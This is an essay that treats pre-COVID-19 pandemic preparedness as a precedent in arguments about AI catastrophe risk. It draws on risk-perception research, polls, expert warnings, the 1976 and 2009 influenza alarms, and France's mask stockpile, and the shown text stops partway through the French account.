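# Pandemic Preparedness Before COVID-19 as a Precedent for AI Catastrophe

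## Dreaded hazards and neglected hazards

Pandemic preparedness is the work that governments, health agencies and international bodies do before an outbreak, such as watching for new pathogens, storing masks and drugs, and writing and rehearsing plans. When COVID-19 spread around the world in early 2020, most countries found they had prepared too little, even though experts had warned of a pandemic for decades and film-makers had dramatised one.

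That record now serves as a precedent in arguments about artificial intelligence. An AI catastrophe would mean mass death or a lasting loss of human control, caused by AI systems or by people who misuse them. Some critics say that societies exaggerate such hazards because they are new and frightening. Their opponents reply that a society can fear a hazard and still fail to prepare for it, and they point to pandemic preparedness before 2020. The critics can draw on psychological studies of which hazards people dread, and their opponents on studies of how people treat rare events that they have seldom or never experienced.

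### How people rate hazards

*Rating the Risks* (1979) describes a study in which the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a local club and a group of risk experts to judge the riskiness of thirty activities and technologies, including vaccinations, power mowers, handguns and nuclear power. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. The experts' scores closely tracked annual deaths, which seems to be nearly all they meant by "risk". Laypeople's scores tracked deaths only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while the experts judged it much less risky.

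Part of that gap came from what lay people expected of a bad year. Almost 40 percent of respondents thought that nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people if the next year turned out disastrous, and over a quarter thought 100,000 or more. The government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. (The expert figure is a shaky yardstick. A committee that later reviewed the study was certain that its authors had understated their margins of error.)

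The researchers then had the same groups rate each item on nine qualities, including whether people face the hazard voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is and how likely a mishap is to kill. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people typically judged voluntary risks to be controllable and well known too. Factor analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, reduced the nine qualities to two dimensions. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) calls these "dread", the degree to which people judge a hazard uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and "unknown risk", the degree to which they judge it new, unobservable, poorly understood and delayed in its effects.

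Ratings of dread and lethality, combined with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk scores of the students and League members almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' scores. Slovic reported in 1987 that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted strict regulation to reduce it.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes related studies that measured error directly, by asking students and League members to estimate yearly American deaths from forty causes after telling them that motor accidents killed 50,000. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which in fact killed about eleven times as many. Slovic and his colleagues attributed these errors to "availability", the habit of judging an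 event likely when instances of it come easily to mind. A vivid film can make a hazard seem more likely, and so can discussion of a remote one, whatever the evidence for it. Leading recombinant DNA researchers, for example, drew public attention to the hypothetical risk that newly created organisms might escape. They won praise for their candour but soon regretted it, as the scariest scenarios got the widest publicity.

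Applied to AI, this argument implies that people will probably overrate the chance of catastrophe, and that lawmakers who listen to them will regulate too strictly. An AI catastrophe would be lethal on a vast scale, beyond most people's control and involuntary for nearly everyone. The technology is new, and its workings are poorly understood. Films have made the result easy to picture, and the developers themselves talk about the danger in public.

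This argument is only partly right. The two dimensions describe how people perceive a hazard, and people may perceive a hazard as lethal and uncontrollable because it is. The study of forty causes of death could identify errors only by comparing people's estimates with public health statistics, and no such statistics exist for AI catastrophe. Slovic and colleagues also wrote of nuclear power that the same quirks of memory and imagination that inflate public fears can keep experts from seeing how a system might fail.

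Some psychologists go further and argue that strong fear of such events is not a bias. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, count pandemics among dread risks, which are rare events that kill many people at once. They simulated the deaths of a fifth of one age group in a population the size of the United States, either all at once or over ten years. The sudden deaths led to a greater loss of person-years over the following century, especially when the victims were children and young adults, because their future children were never born. This argument concerns how bad a sudden disaster is, and it depends on counting people never born as a loss. It gives no reason to think such a disaster is more likely, so it is only a partial answer to the critics.

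The label also doesn't show whether the public feared pandemics, because the original study covered thirty activities and technologies and did not include natural epidemics.

### What people do when nothing has happened yet

A different line of experiments suggests the opposite. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave one hundred students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half of the students read the odds and payoffs on a screen. The other half saw only two buttons and could press either one as often as they liked to see what it paid. When they felt confident enough, they made one choice for real money.

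One of the six problems resembles buying insurance. A student could accept a certain loss of 3 points or run a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The average loss from the gamble is 3.2 points, so the certain loss is slightly better. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent took the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

The button-pressers went wrong partly because they stopped early. Across all the problems, the median student made only fifteen draws, split between the two buttons, and in so few draws a rare outcome tends to turn up less often than its true odds imply, or never. In the insurance problem, twelve of the twenty-five students had seen the big loss less often than expected, and all twelve gambled. Of the thirteen who had seen it at least as often as expected, only six gambled. The students also gave more weight to recent draws. The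 second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 percent.

Fox and Hadar objected that this might be sampling error, since people who never see an event are likely to underweight it. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that sampling error does not explain the whole effect. The dispute matters little for pandemics, because sampling error alone would be enough to make people underweight them. Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, cite an insurance industry model that puts the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic on the scale of 1918 at between 0.5 and 1 percent. At those odds, if each year is independent, between 67 and 82 percent of forty-year careers in government would pass without one.

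The experiment's subjects were students playing for cents, so the results may not apply to health ministries, and "rare" meant a probability of 20 percent or less, far above the yearly odds of a severe pandemic. Still, behaviour outside the laboratory looks similar. Slovic and colleagues report that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after a quake and then decline steadily as memories fade. They also quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that residents of flood plains treated the largest recent flood as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Matt Boyd, a New Zealand researcher, describes a recent case on a University of Otago blog. A resident of Westport, a town hit by a "1 in 100 year" flood, knew that it had flooded before but "thought 'the last one was it'". Funding for pandemic preparedness has followed the same pattern. In Think Global Health, staff of the Institute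 for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, quote a 2017 World Bank passage on a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which funds pour in during an outbreak and stop when the headlines do.

The way a purchase is presented also matters. Schoemaker and Kunreuther, among others whom Slovic and colleagues cite, noted that people often reverse a decision about insurance when the same choice is presented as one between a gamble and a small certain loss. A mask stockpile is a small certain loss, since it appears in every budget and goes unused in most years.

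People both overrate and underrate rare disasters. In the Haifa experiment, students who read the odds gave rare events too much weight, and students who sampled gave them too little. People answering a survey about dread react to a hazard that someone has named for them and give up nothing by answering, whereas officials setting a budget must decide whether to give up money this year, after a run of years in which the disaster did not come. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) lists what makes people protect themselves against rare, severe losses and what shapes their perception of risks from technology as separate questions. High stated fear of a hazard is therefore no evidence that it gets too much money, or even enough.

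This reconciliation shows that fear and underspending can coexist, but not why they did before 2020. Officials had many written descriptions of pandemic risk, which, according to the experimental evidence, should have led them to give it more weight. Some other factor, in budgets or politics, must also have contributed to the underspending.

### How much spending counts as neglect

Neglect, in the sense that matters for the comparison, means spending or preparing far less than the expected loss from a hazard would justify. The expected annual loss is the yearly probability of an event multiplied by its cost, summed over events of different severity:

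expected annual loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

For example, a hypothetical disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year and a cost of $10 trillion adds $100 billion to expected annual losses, though in most years it costs nothing. Insurers use this kind of calculation to set premiums.

Fan and colleagues did the sum for influenza. They measured severity in extra deaths per 10,000 people and fitted a curve for the yearly probability r(s) of a pandemic worse than severity s:

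r(s) = [1 + m(1 − f)s]^−(1 + 1/(1 − f))

Here m sets the scale, and f sets how slowly the probability falls as pandemics get worse. Their estimate of f was −2, which makes the exponent −4/3. At the severe end of such a curve, a pandemic twice as deadly is only about two and a half times less likely, so the worst pandemics account for most of the expected deaths. Severe pandemics contribute 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year and moderate ones 0.05. In a world of about 7.35 billion people, that comes to roughly 720,000 deaths a year, about 95 percent of them from severe pandemics. An official who has lived through only one or two mild pandemics has not experienced the kind that accounts for most of this total.

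Fan and colleagues then put a money value on those deaths, using studies of how much people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying. Adding lost income brought the total to about $500 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of global income. In earlier studies, income losses alone averaged about $80 billion a year. Anyone who distrusts the pricing of lives can use the smaller figure, so the comparison should include both.

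By comparison, the institute's researchers count $6.5 billion of international aid for pandemic preparedness between 1990 and 2021, less than 1% of health aid. That averages about $0.2 billion a year, or one dollar for every $2,500 of expected loss, even though the period includes the first two years of COVID-19.

The $6.5 billion covers only aid and leaves out what countries spent on their own laboratories, stockpiles and planners, so the ratio of 2,500 to one does not describe the world's total effort. Further spending is worthwhile as long as each extra dollar would avert more than a dollar of expected loss. Because preparation can't prevent the whole loss, the right sum to spend is far below $500 billion.

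An expert panel for the G20 group of large economies recommended that donors add $15 billion a year for pandemic preparedness over five years. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, cites an estimate by Dobson and colleagues that preventing the spread of animal viruses to humans at or near the source might cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year.

| | Per year | Share of the $500 billion estimate | Share of the $80 billion estimate (income only) |
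|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness aid, 1990–2021 | $0.2 billion | 0.04% | 0.25% |
| Extra donor spending, G20 panel | $15 billion | 3% | 19% |
| Prevention at the animal source | $20–30 billion | 4–6% | 25–38% |

The shares are also break-even points. The G20 panel's money would pay for itself if it cut expected losses by 3 percent on the full estimate, which seems easy, or by 19 percent on the narrow one, which is hard. Sharma and colleagues concede that the effectiveness of prevention at the source is uncertain, and how far preparedness lowers deaths is also contested. On the other hand, the $500 billion estimate covers only influenza. The newer modelling that Sharma and colleagues report puts expected deaths at about 2.5 million a year, more than three times the earlier figure, with roughly a 20 percent chance per decade of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. That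 modelling had the benefit of hindsight, whereas the $500 billion estimate was published before the first case in Wuhan.

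## How far pandemics were feared and foreseen before 2020

The psychometric studies of the 1970s did not cover natural epidemics, so the claim that people dreaded a pandemic needs other evidence. People who make the claim tend to cite films, opinion polls and official warnings together, as if they were the same kind of evidence. A popular film shows that audiences could imagine a pandemic, and a written warning shows that someone had told the government about the risk. Of these, only polls can show that people worried about a pandemic.

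### *Contagion* and other fiction

Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* (2011) follows a respiratory virus that passes from bats to pigs to people and kills 26 million worldwide. Soderbergh and his screenwriter, Scott Burns, wanted scientists to find the story sound. *Mailman School Virus Hunter Ian Lipkin Puts Science on Screen in "Contagion"* (Wallis, 2011) names the virologist Ian Lipkin, the author Laurie Garrett and the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant as the film's three senior advisers. Lipkin and a colleague at Columbia University designed the fictional virus by splicing together genetic sequences from bat and pig viruses. They modelled it on Nipah, a real bat virus that had reached people through pigs in Malaysia and through contaminated palm sap in Bangladesh. Lipkin also spent 21 days on set and approved the maps of the virus's spread, which he thought should follow air routes.

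Specialists who saw *Contagion* on its release mostly admired it. Thomas Frieden, then head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Medical Xpress (2011) that an outbreak like the one it depicts was "very plausible". Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, called it one of the most accurate outbreak films he had seen (CIDRAP News, *'Contagion' portrays extreme but not impossible scenario*, 2011).

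They complained mainly about the vaccine, which the film's scientists begin to distribute about four and a half months after identifying the virus. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, said this would never happen, while Fauci found it only slightly unrealistic. According to PBS, the CDC said a vaccine for a new threat could take longer than the four to six months needed for seasonal flu. In 2020 the first fully tested vaccine reached the public about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus.

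The film's parallels with COVID-19 include an animal virus, rapid spread by air travel, "social distancing", and a blogger who sells a herbal cure. But its virus kills a far larger share of the people it infects and spreads easily by touch, whereas the coronavirus spread mainly through the air. Ruth Lynfield, Minnesota's state epidemiologist, noted in 2011 that a real response would involve far more state and local work on measures other than drugs and vaccines. For most people in 2020, the response consisted of such measures, including closed schools and cancelled gatherings. Osterholm thought the film understated shortages, because a severe pandemic could interrupt the supply of goods the whole world depends on.

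*Contagion* was widely seen, taking about $136 million at the box office worldwide. By the end of 2019 it ranked 270th in the Warner Bros. catalogue. Sperling (2020) reports in *'Contagion,' Steven Soderbergh's 2011 thriller, is climbing up the charts* that it had risen to second by early March 2020, behind only the Harry Potter films. The director Barry Jenkins told Sperling that he had paid $12.99 to watch it again to see how well it matched the news. Google searches for the film ran at 4 to 8 percent of their eventual peak through most of 2019, then jumped in January 2020, according to Statista's *Searches for 'Contagion Movie' Spike on Google* (2020).

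The film's audience came back after the outbreak had started, so its popularity in 2020 is evidence of fear that year, but little evidence of what people felt in 2015 or 2019.

Other pandemic fiction besides *Contagion* reached large audiences, including the film *Outbreak* (1995) and the novel *Station Eleven* (2014). Trusted Reviews noted that *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player tries to infect the world, topped Apple's chart of paid games in early 2020. Interest also revived in *The Eyes of Darkness*, a 1981 thriller by Dean Koontz about a virus named "Wuhan-400" in later editions. We Got This Covered's *Contagion's Now The Second-Hottest Movie In Warner Bros. Library Thanks To Coronavirus* reported that it ranked third on an Amazon bestseller chart. The name is a coincidence, since among thousands of thrillers a few will resemble whatever happens next. In the first edition, the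 virus was a Soviet weapon called Gorki-400, and Koontz only later moved it to China.

### What the polls found

Fiction had made pandemics easy to picture. How much people said they worried about one depended a good deal on how pollsters worded the question.

The least worry appears where people had to choose. For Pew Research Center's *Middle Easterners See Religious and Ethnic Hatred as Top Global Threat* (2014), interviewers asked 48,643 people in 44 countries which of five dangers posed the greatest threat to the world. "AIDS and other infectious diseases" came last among Americans, at 7 percent. It drew 4 percent in Britain and 1 percent in Germany. It came first in five African countries, with 44 percent in Uganda, but the wording suggests that many of those respondents had in mind an epidemic they were already living with. Across the 28 countries that Pew polled in both years, the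 median share choosing disease fell from 14 percent in 2007 to 10 percent in 2014. (Interviewing ended in early June 2014, before the Ebola outbreak in West Africa became a major international story.)

A forced choice hides moderate worry, since someone who fears nuclear weapons slightly more than disease is counted as not choosing disease. Pew also asked Americans about each threat separately. In Pew Research Center's *Public Uncertain, Divided Over America's Place in the World*, from 2016, 60 percent called the rapid spread of infectious diseases a major threat to the country, up from 52 percent during the Ebola crisis in August 2014. Respondents could call any number of threats major, however, and most also gave that answer for the militant group ISIS (80 percent), cyberattacks (72 percent) and global economic instability (67 percent). Disease ranked fourth of eight, and the average across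 all eight was also 60 percent.

Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears comes closest to measuring dread, because it asks people how afraid they are. *America's Top Fears 2019* (Sheth, 2019) reports the answers of 1,219 adults in July 2019, five months before the first known cases of COVID-19. Of these, 42.8 percent said they were afraid or very afraid of "a pandemic or a major epidemic", ranking it 31st of 88 fears. The year before, the figure was 38.6 percent, and the fear ranked 32nd of 95 (Chapman University, *The Complete List of Fears, 2018*, 2018).

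In both years, far more Americans feared corrupt officials, polluted water and the illness of loved ones than feared a pandemic. A pandemic scored just below terrorism and a nuclear attack, and above a nuclear meltdown, the accident behind much of the fear of nuclear power that Slovic and his colleagues had studied. About two in five Americans feared a pandemic, but far fewer feared the ordinary form of the disease that most official planners had in mind. Only 16.5 percent feared catching seasonal influenza, slightly fewer than feared the side effects of the vaccine against it.

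International evidence from the last years before the pandemic is thinner. ComRes (2017), in its *Global Challenges Foundation* survey, questioned 8,101 adults under 65 in eight countries. According to a news report on the Nanyang Technological University website, 84 percent of them considered climate change a global catastrophic risk, and many saw it as a bigger threat than epidemics. The same year, Pew polled almost 42,000 people in 38 countries about threats to their nations. Pew did not include disease among the threats, which Courthouse News lists as ISIS, climate change, cyberattacks, the economy, refugees and the power of three large states.

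Public worry about infectious disease rose quickly once COVID-19 was spreading. In March 2020, 79 percent of Americans called infectious disease a major threat, and it moved to the top of the list of international threats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat* (2020). The figure was 73 percent among people interviewed before the national emergency of 13 March and 84 percent among those interviewed afterwards.

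### Whether people felt at risk themselves

People can fear pandemics in general without expecting to catch anything themselves. Lages, Debbeler and colleagues ran four online surveys in Germany between 2006 and 2018, with 1,971 participants in all (*Dynamic Risk Perceptions in Times of Avian and Seasonal Influenza Epidemics*, 2021). They asked participants to rate how likely they were to catch bird flu, seasonal flu and a common cold that year, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

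The average for bird flu stayed between 1.2 and 1.5. It was lowest in spring 2006, while the virus was spreading among birds in Germany. The average was between 2.9 and 3.7 for seasonal flu and between 5.0 and 6.0 for colds, and both rose in season. Participants also thought they were less likely than the average person of their age and sex to catch each of the three illnesses, which psychologists call optimistic bias.

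The low scores for bird flu are not evidence of complacency. No one in Germany had ever caught it, so participants who answered "very unlikely" were right. The question also concerned the chance of infection within a year, so a person could sensibly answer 1 while dreading a human pandemic of bird flu. The exact averages also warrant caution because the participants were volunteers, younger and much better educated than Germans in general.

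Still, expectations of this kind may matter more for behaviour than dread does. Lages and colleagues cite a 2007 review of vaccination studies, in which people's decisions to get vaccinated correlated at 0.26 with how likely they thought the disease was and at 0.16 with how severe they thought it was. Both correlations are weak, but if the same pattern holds for other precautions, people will take few precautions against a disease they consider terrible but unlikely.

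When applied to disease, "dread" as Slovic defined it may not be a single thing. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine of the standard psychometric measures to American opinion about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophe, fatality and felt dread grouped together in every case, but ratings of how uncontrollable and involuntary the risk was formed a separate factor in half of them. Someone might therefore consider an epidemic deadly and frightening but believe they can avoid it by washing their hands and staying at home. These data come from after 2020, so they can't show where a future pandemic would have stood on the dread scale in, say, 2018.

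The polls support only a weak version of the premise. Before 2020, many Americans said they feared a pandemic when asked, but few people in rich countries ranked disease among the world's greatest dangers, and worry rose and fell with the news. The claim that governments neglected a hazard the public intensely dreaded therefore overstates the public's dread. The evidence that governments ignored what they knew is much stronger.

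### What experts and officials warned of

Britain's National Risk Register, a list of possible emergencies that the government first published in 2008, ranked pandemic influenza highest for impact. The 2017 edition described a pandemic in which up to half the population might fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people might die.

American intelligence agencies warned of a pandemic just as plainly, and in one case more specifically. *Global Trends 2025*, which the National Intelligence Council published in 2008, described a new, highly transmissible respiratory illness with no adequate treatment. The council thought it would probably emerge where people live densely and close to animals, as in parts of China and Southeast Asia. It considered bird flu the most likely cause but also named the coronavirus behind SARS, a disease that had spread from China to more than two dozen countries in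 2003. In 2018 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to Congress said that MERS, another coronavirus, and two strains of influenza could cause a pandemic if they began to spread easily between people. The January 2019 assessment warned that the country remained vulnerable to the next influenza pandemic or other large outbreak.

The best-known warning came from Bill Gates, the Microsoft co-founder whose foundation funds a great deal of health research. In a 2015 TED talk, given as the Ebola epidemic receded, he argued that if anything killed more than ten million people in the coming decades, it would most likely be an infectious virus rather than a war. He said Ebola had been relatively easy to contain, partly because most patients were too ill to travel by the time they were contagious. He worried about a virus whose carriers would feel well enough to board a plane, as was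 later true of the new coronavirus.

In February 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) updated its list of diseases that urgently needed research. The list included SARS and MERS, as well as "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. COVID-19 fitted both entries because it was a new disease caused by a close relative of the SARS virus. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel that the WHO and the World Bank had set up after Ebola, published *A World at Risk*. The report described a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 percent of the world economy.

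A few people had worried about a coronavirus in particular. In a 2007 review of research on SARS, four Hong Kong researchers led by Vincent Cheng wrote that the reservoir of SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with the eating of exotic mammals in southern China, was a "time bomb". On 18 October 2019, as Matt Boyd recalls on the University of Otago blog, leaders from business and public bodies met in New York for Event 201, where they rehearsed the response to an imagined coronavirus pandemic that killed 65 million people.

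### The hindsight objection

A list like this is easy to assemble after the event. Experts warn of many disasters, most of which have not happened, and anyone looking back will pick out the warnings that came true, much as readers in 2020 picked out Koontz. To judge pandemic warnings fairly, we need to know how they ranked among other warnings at the time and how closely they described what came.

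Pandemics ranked high on general lists of risks before 2020, though seldom first. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* (2018) gave them one of its ten chapters on catastrophic risks, alongside asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2019* (2019), respondents scored global risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The spread of infectious diseases came tenth for impact and missed the top ten for likelihood. It had come second for impact in the 2015 edition, whose respondents answered during the Ebola outbreak, so these well-informed people's attention seems to have followed the news much as the public's did. The American threat assessment of 2019 opened with cyberattacks and put disease in its last chapter on global threats. Britain's risk register was unusual among general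 risk lists in putting a pandemic at the top.

A minister who read all of this in 2018 would have found pandemics among a dozen or so serious dangers, with no date attached. Some of the experts were also reassuring about the worst case. Fauci said in 2011 that an outbreak like the one in *Contagion* could certainly happen but was "extremely unlikely", and several of the experts that Medical Xpress consulted thought the odds were long against a virus being both so deadly and so contagious. (They had a point. The virus that arrived in 2019 was very contagious and much less deadly than the one in the film.)

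Boyd calls COVID-19 a "black elephant", a disaster that experts widely predict and consider extremely likely, but that people afterwards pass off as an unforeseeable "black swan". Experts did widely predict a pandemic, but "extremely likely" is too strong without a time period. Sharma and colleagues report a 20 percent chance per decade of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19. At that rate, one is likely within a lifetime but unlikely during any one government's time in office.

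The objection is correct that no one foresaw the timing, but a government can estimate its expected annual loss from pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. Governments had better grounds for that estimate than for most other risks on the lists, because influenza pandemics had struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while no one in recorded history had seen a supervolcano or an asteroid kill on a comparable scale.

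The objection is stronger for the kind of virus. Specialists had repeatedly named coronaviruses, but official plans mostly did not reflect this. Britain's 2017 risk register listed other new infectious diseases separately from pandemic influenza, with a projected toll of up to 100 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. Boyd writes that New Zealand's pandemic plan covered only influenza. In 2017 he and a colleague began to model when closing the border in a pandemic might make economic sense, and they took a research proposal to the Ministry of Health. Officials told them that border closure would never be a policy option, so there was no money to study it. Border closure became central to New Zealand's response in 2020.

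It is hard to say how much of this was negligence. Much of what the warnings called for, such as laboratories, hospital capacity and stores of protective equipment, would have helped against either influenza or a coronavirus, so the failure to provide it can't be blamed on a wrong guess about the pathogen. The narrow focus on influenza is easier to defend. Influenza had caused all four of those pandemics, whereas SARS and MERS together had killed fewer than 2,000 people by the end of 2019.

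## The 1976 and 2009 influenza alarms and France's mask stockpile

Governments sometimes acted on warnings of a pandemic. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an influenza pandemic that never came. In 2009 European governments spent heavily on one that turned out milder than they had feared. Critics treated both as false alarms, and some of the French officials they attacked believe the criticism helps explain why France had so few masks in 2020. If they are right, a country that acts on one warning can end up less prepared for the next danger.

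### Swine flu in 1976

In early February 1976, influenza was spreading among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary strain, but the CDC found that a few samples contained swine flu, a virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests indicated that it had spread from person to person and infected more than 200 recruits. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) attributes fears of a repeat to the severity of the 1918 pandemic and signs that pandemics came in cycles.

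*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the response from the inside, as David Sencer was director of the CDC at the time. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, but the CDC had found it months before the next influenza season, which for once gave manufacturers time to produce a vaccine. But they grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished that year's batch. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for several months. The government therefore had to decide within weeks, before anyone knew whether the virus would spread beyond the base.

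On 13 March the health secretary received a memo with four options, ranging from leaving vaccination to the market to offering it to the whole population. The CDC recommended vaccinating everyone, and the memo argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford agreed, and Congress approved $137 million.

One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist whose laboratory prepared the vaccine strain, recalls in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* that he insisted on vaccinating at once. Health officials worried that if they waited for the virus to reappear, it would spread faster than they could vaccinate.

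Manufacturers would not release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. Sencer and Millar think this made the public suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. Three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, and the press covered the deaths heavily, although investigators found no evidence that the vaccine had caused them. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine.

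*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* cites an estimate that the 1976 vaccine multiplied the risk of the syndrome by 7.6, or about ten extra cases per million vaccinations. Sencer and Millar report that 45 million people were vaccinated in ten weeks, so the vaccine would have caused about 450 cases. Between 3 and 10 percent of patients die of the syndrome, which implies 14 to 45 deaths.

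In a severe pandemic, the vaccine would have saved many more people than that. But in the months after the outbreak no one found a case outside Fort Dix. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December 1976, and it never recovered. Four days later the *New York Times* ran an opinion article titled "Swine Flu Fiasco", which blamed political expediency and the self-interest of health officials. In February a new health secretary dismissed Sencer.

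Sencer and Millar are defending their own record, and they still hold that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. But they accept that the decision to start vaccinating because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserves "serious question and debate". Storing the vaccine would have cost nearly as much and delayed protection if the virus had returned, but it would have spared hundreds of people a dangerous illness. The case against the programme therefore applies mainly to giving the vaccine so early, and much less to making it.

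The United States kept planning for pandemics despite the embarrassment. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* reports that before 1976, health officials mostly planned for a pandemic only after a new virus had appeared, although the surgeon general had set out a framework in 1960. It dates the modern era of planning from 1978, two years after the false alarm.

### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

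In spring 2009 a new influenza virus of partly swine origin spread from Mexico. The WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, when it knew of fewer than 150 deaths. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by August 2010, when the WHO declared the pandemic over. By then several governments had bought vaccines and drugs for a far more severe pandemic.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), made up of members of national parliaments, took up the complaint. In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010), a British member of parliament, accused the WHO, European Union agencies and national governments of distorting public health priorities. He was quoted calling H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was" (PharmaTimes, *Pharma slammed over "the pandemic that never was"*). On 24 June the assembly endorsed his committee's conclusions in a resolution that passed with 60 votes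 in favour, one against and one abstention (Intellectual Property Watch, *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances*, 2010). PACE (2010) said there was "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO", and that governments had wasted large sums and frightened people without good reason. A report in the *British Medical Journal* that month was similarly critical.

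The WHO denied that drug companies had influenced its decisions and said that "pandemic" describes how far a disease has spread, regardless of how deadly it is. By that definition the declaration was correct, and the WHO had said at the time that it expected the pandemic to be moderate. The definition may be sound, but it was bound to mislead a public that associated the word with the 1918 flu.

Laboratory counts also miss people who die without being tested. Researchers later estimated from models that the pandemic killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year. Seasonal influenza kills about as many in an ordinary year, although the victims in 2009 were much younger. The pandemic was milder than governments had prepared for, as Flynn said, but he was wrong to suggest that it hardly happened.

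Neither figure shows whether governments were wrong to prepare, since they had to order vaccine before they knew how severe the pandemic would be. Roselyne Bachelot, France's health minister at the time, made this argument to a parliamentary inquiry in 2020, saying that the virus was less virulent than bird flu but could have mutated.

### How France built up its masks and lost them

France began stockpiling medical supplies in the early 2000s, after the anthrax letters in the United States. In 2005 the H5N1 strain of bird flu was spreading quickly among birds and killing many of the people who caught it. *Évaluation des politiques publiques face aux grandes pandémies* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), the report of a Senate inquiry, traces what the government did next.

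With no vaccine or suitable drug available, the state decided to buy a billion each of two kinds of mask. Surgical masks, which catch the wearer's droplets, were for the sick and the people around them. Planners assumed that 25 to 30 percent of the population would fall ill and that each patient would need a box of 50, which comes to nearly a billion masks. FFP2 masks, a European grade of filtering mask that protects the wearer, were for health workers, police, customs officers and others whose jobs exposed them to the virus.

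The government also paid French firms to make masks in France. Xavier Bertrand, health minister from 2005 to 2007, recalled that his Chinese counterpart had warned him China would supply itself first if an epidemic struck there. In 2007 parliament created a separate agency, EPRUS, to manage the stockpile.

By April 2010 France had a billion surgical masks and 700 million FFP2 masks, according to Didier Houssin, who was the government's health director from 2005 to 2011. His evidence to the National Assembly appears in Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Didier Houssin* (2020). (Witnesses and documents disagree about the total. Bachelot put it at 2.2 billion, because she had ordered 500 million more at the end of the pandemic.)

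Bachelot had also bought a great deal of vaccine for an epidemic that proved much milder than expected. Both houses of parliament opened inquiries, and she testified to one for three and a half hours. Police questioned senior health officials after a referral from the national audit court, but nothing came of it. Ten years later, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), she said the mockery and accusations had been so violent and unjust that she could understand if they had made some of her successors afraid. She suggested that people had perhaps concluded it was riskier to do too much than too little.

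The stock of FFP2 masks ran down first. These masks expired after three years, or five if bought from 2009 onward. In July 2011 a public health council advised the government to reserve FFP2 masks for the most exposed workers, but also to keep both kinds of mask in the state stockpile. It suggested sending masks close to expiry to hospitals and buying replacements, so that the stock would turn over steadily. In January 2012, with about 500 million FFP2 masks left, the health director proposed buying no more until 2014, and the minister's office agreed.

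In May 2013, before that pause ended, the national defence and security secretariat issued a doctrine that made employers responsible for protecting their workers and left each to decide whether to store masks. The health ministry took this to mean that hospitals would buy their own FFP2 masks, and it ordered none from 2014 until the end of January 2020. Between 2010 and 2016, the state destroyed about 830 million expired ones.

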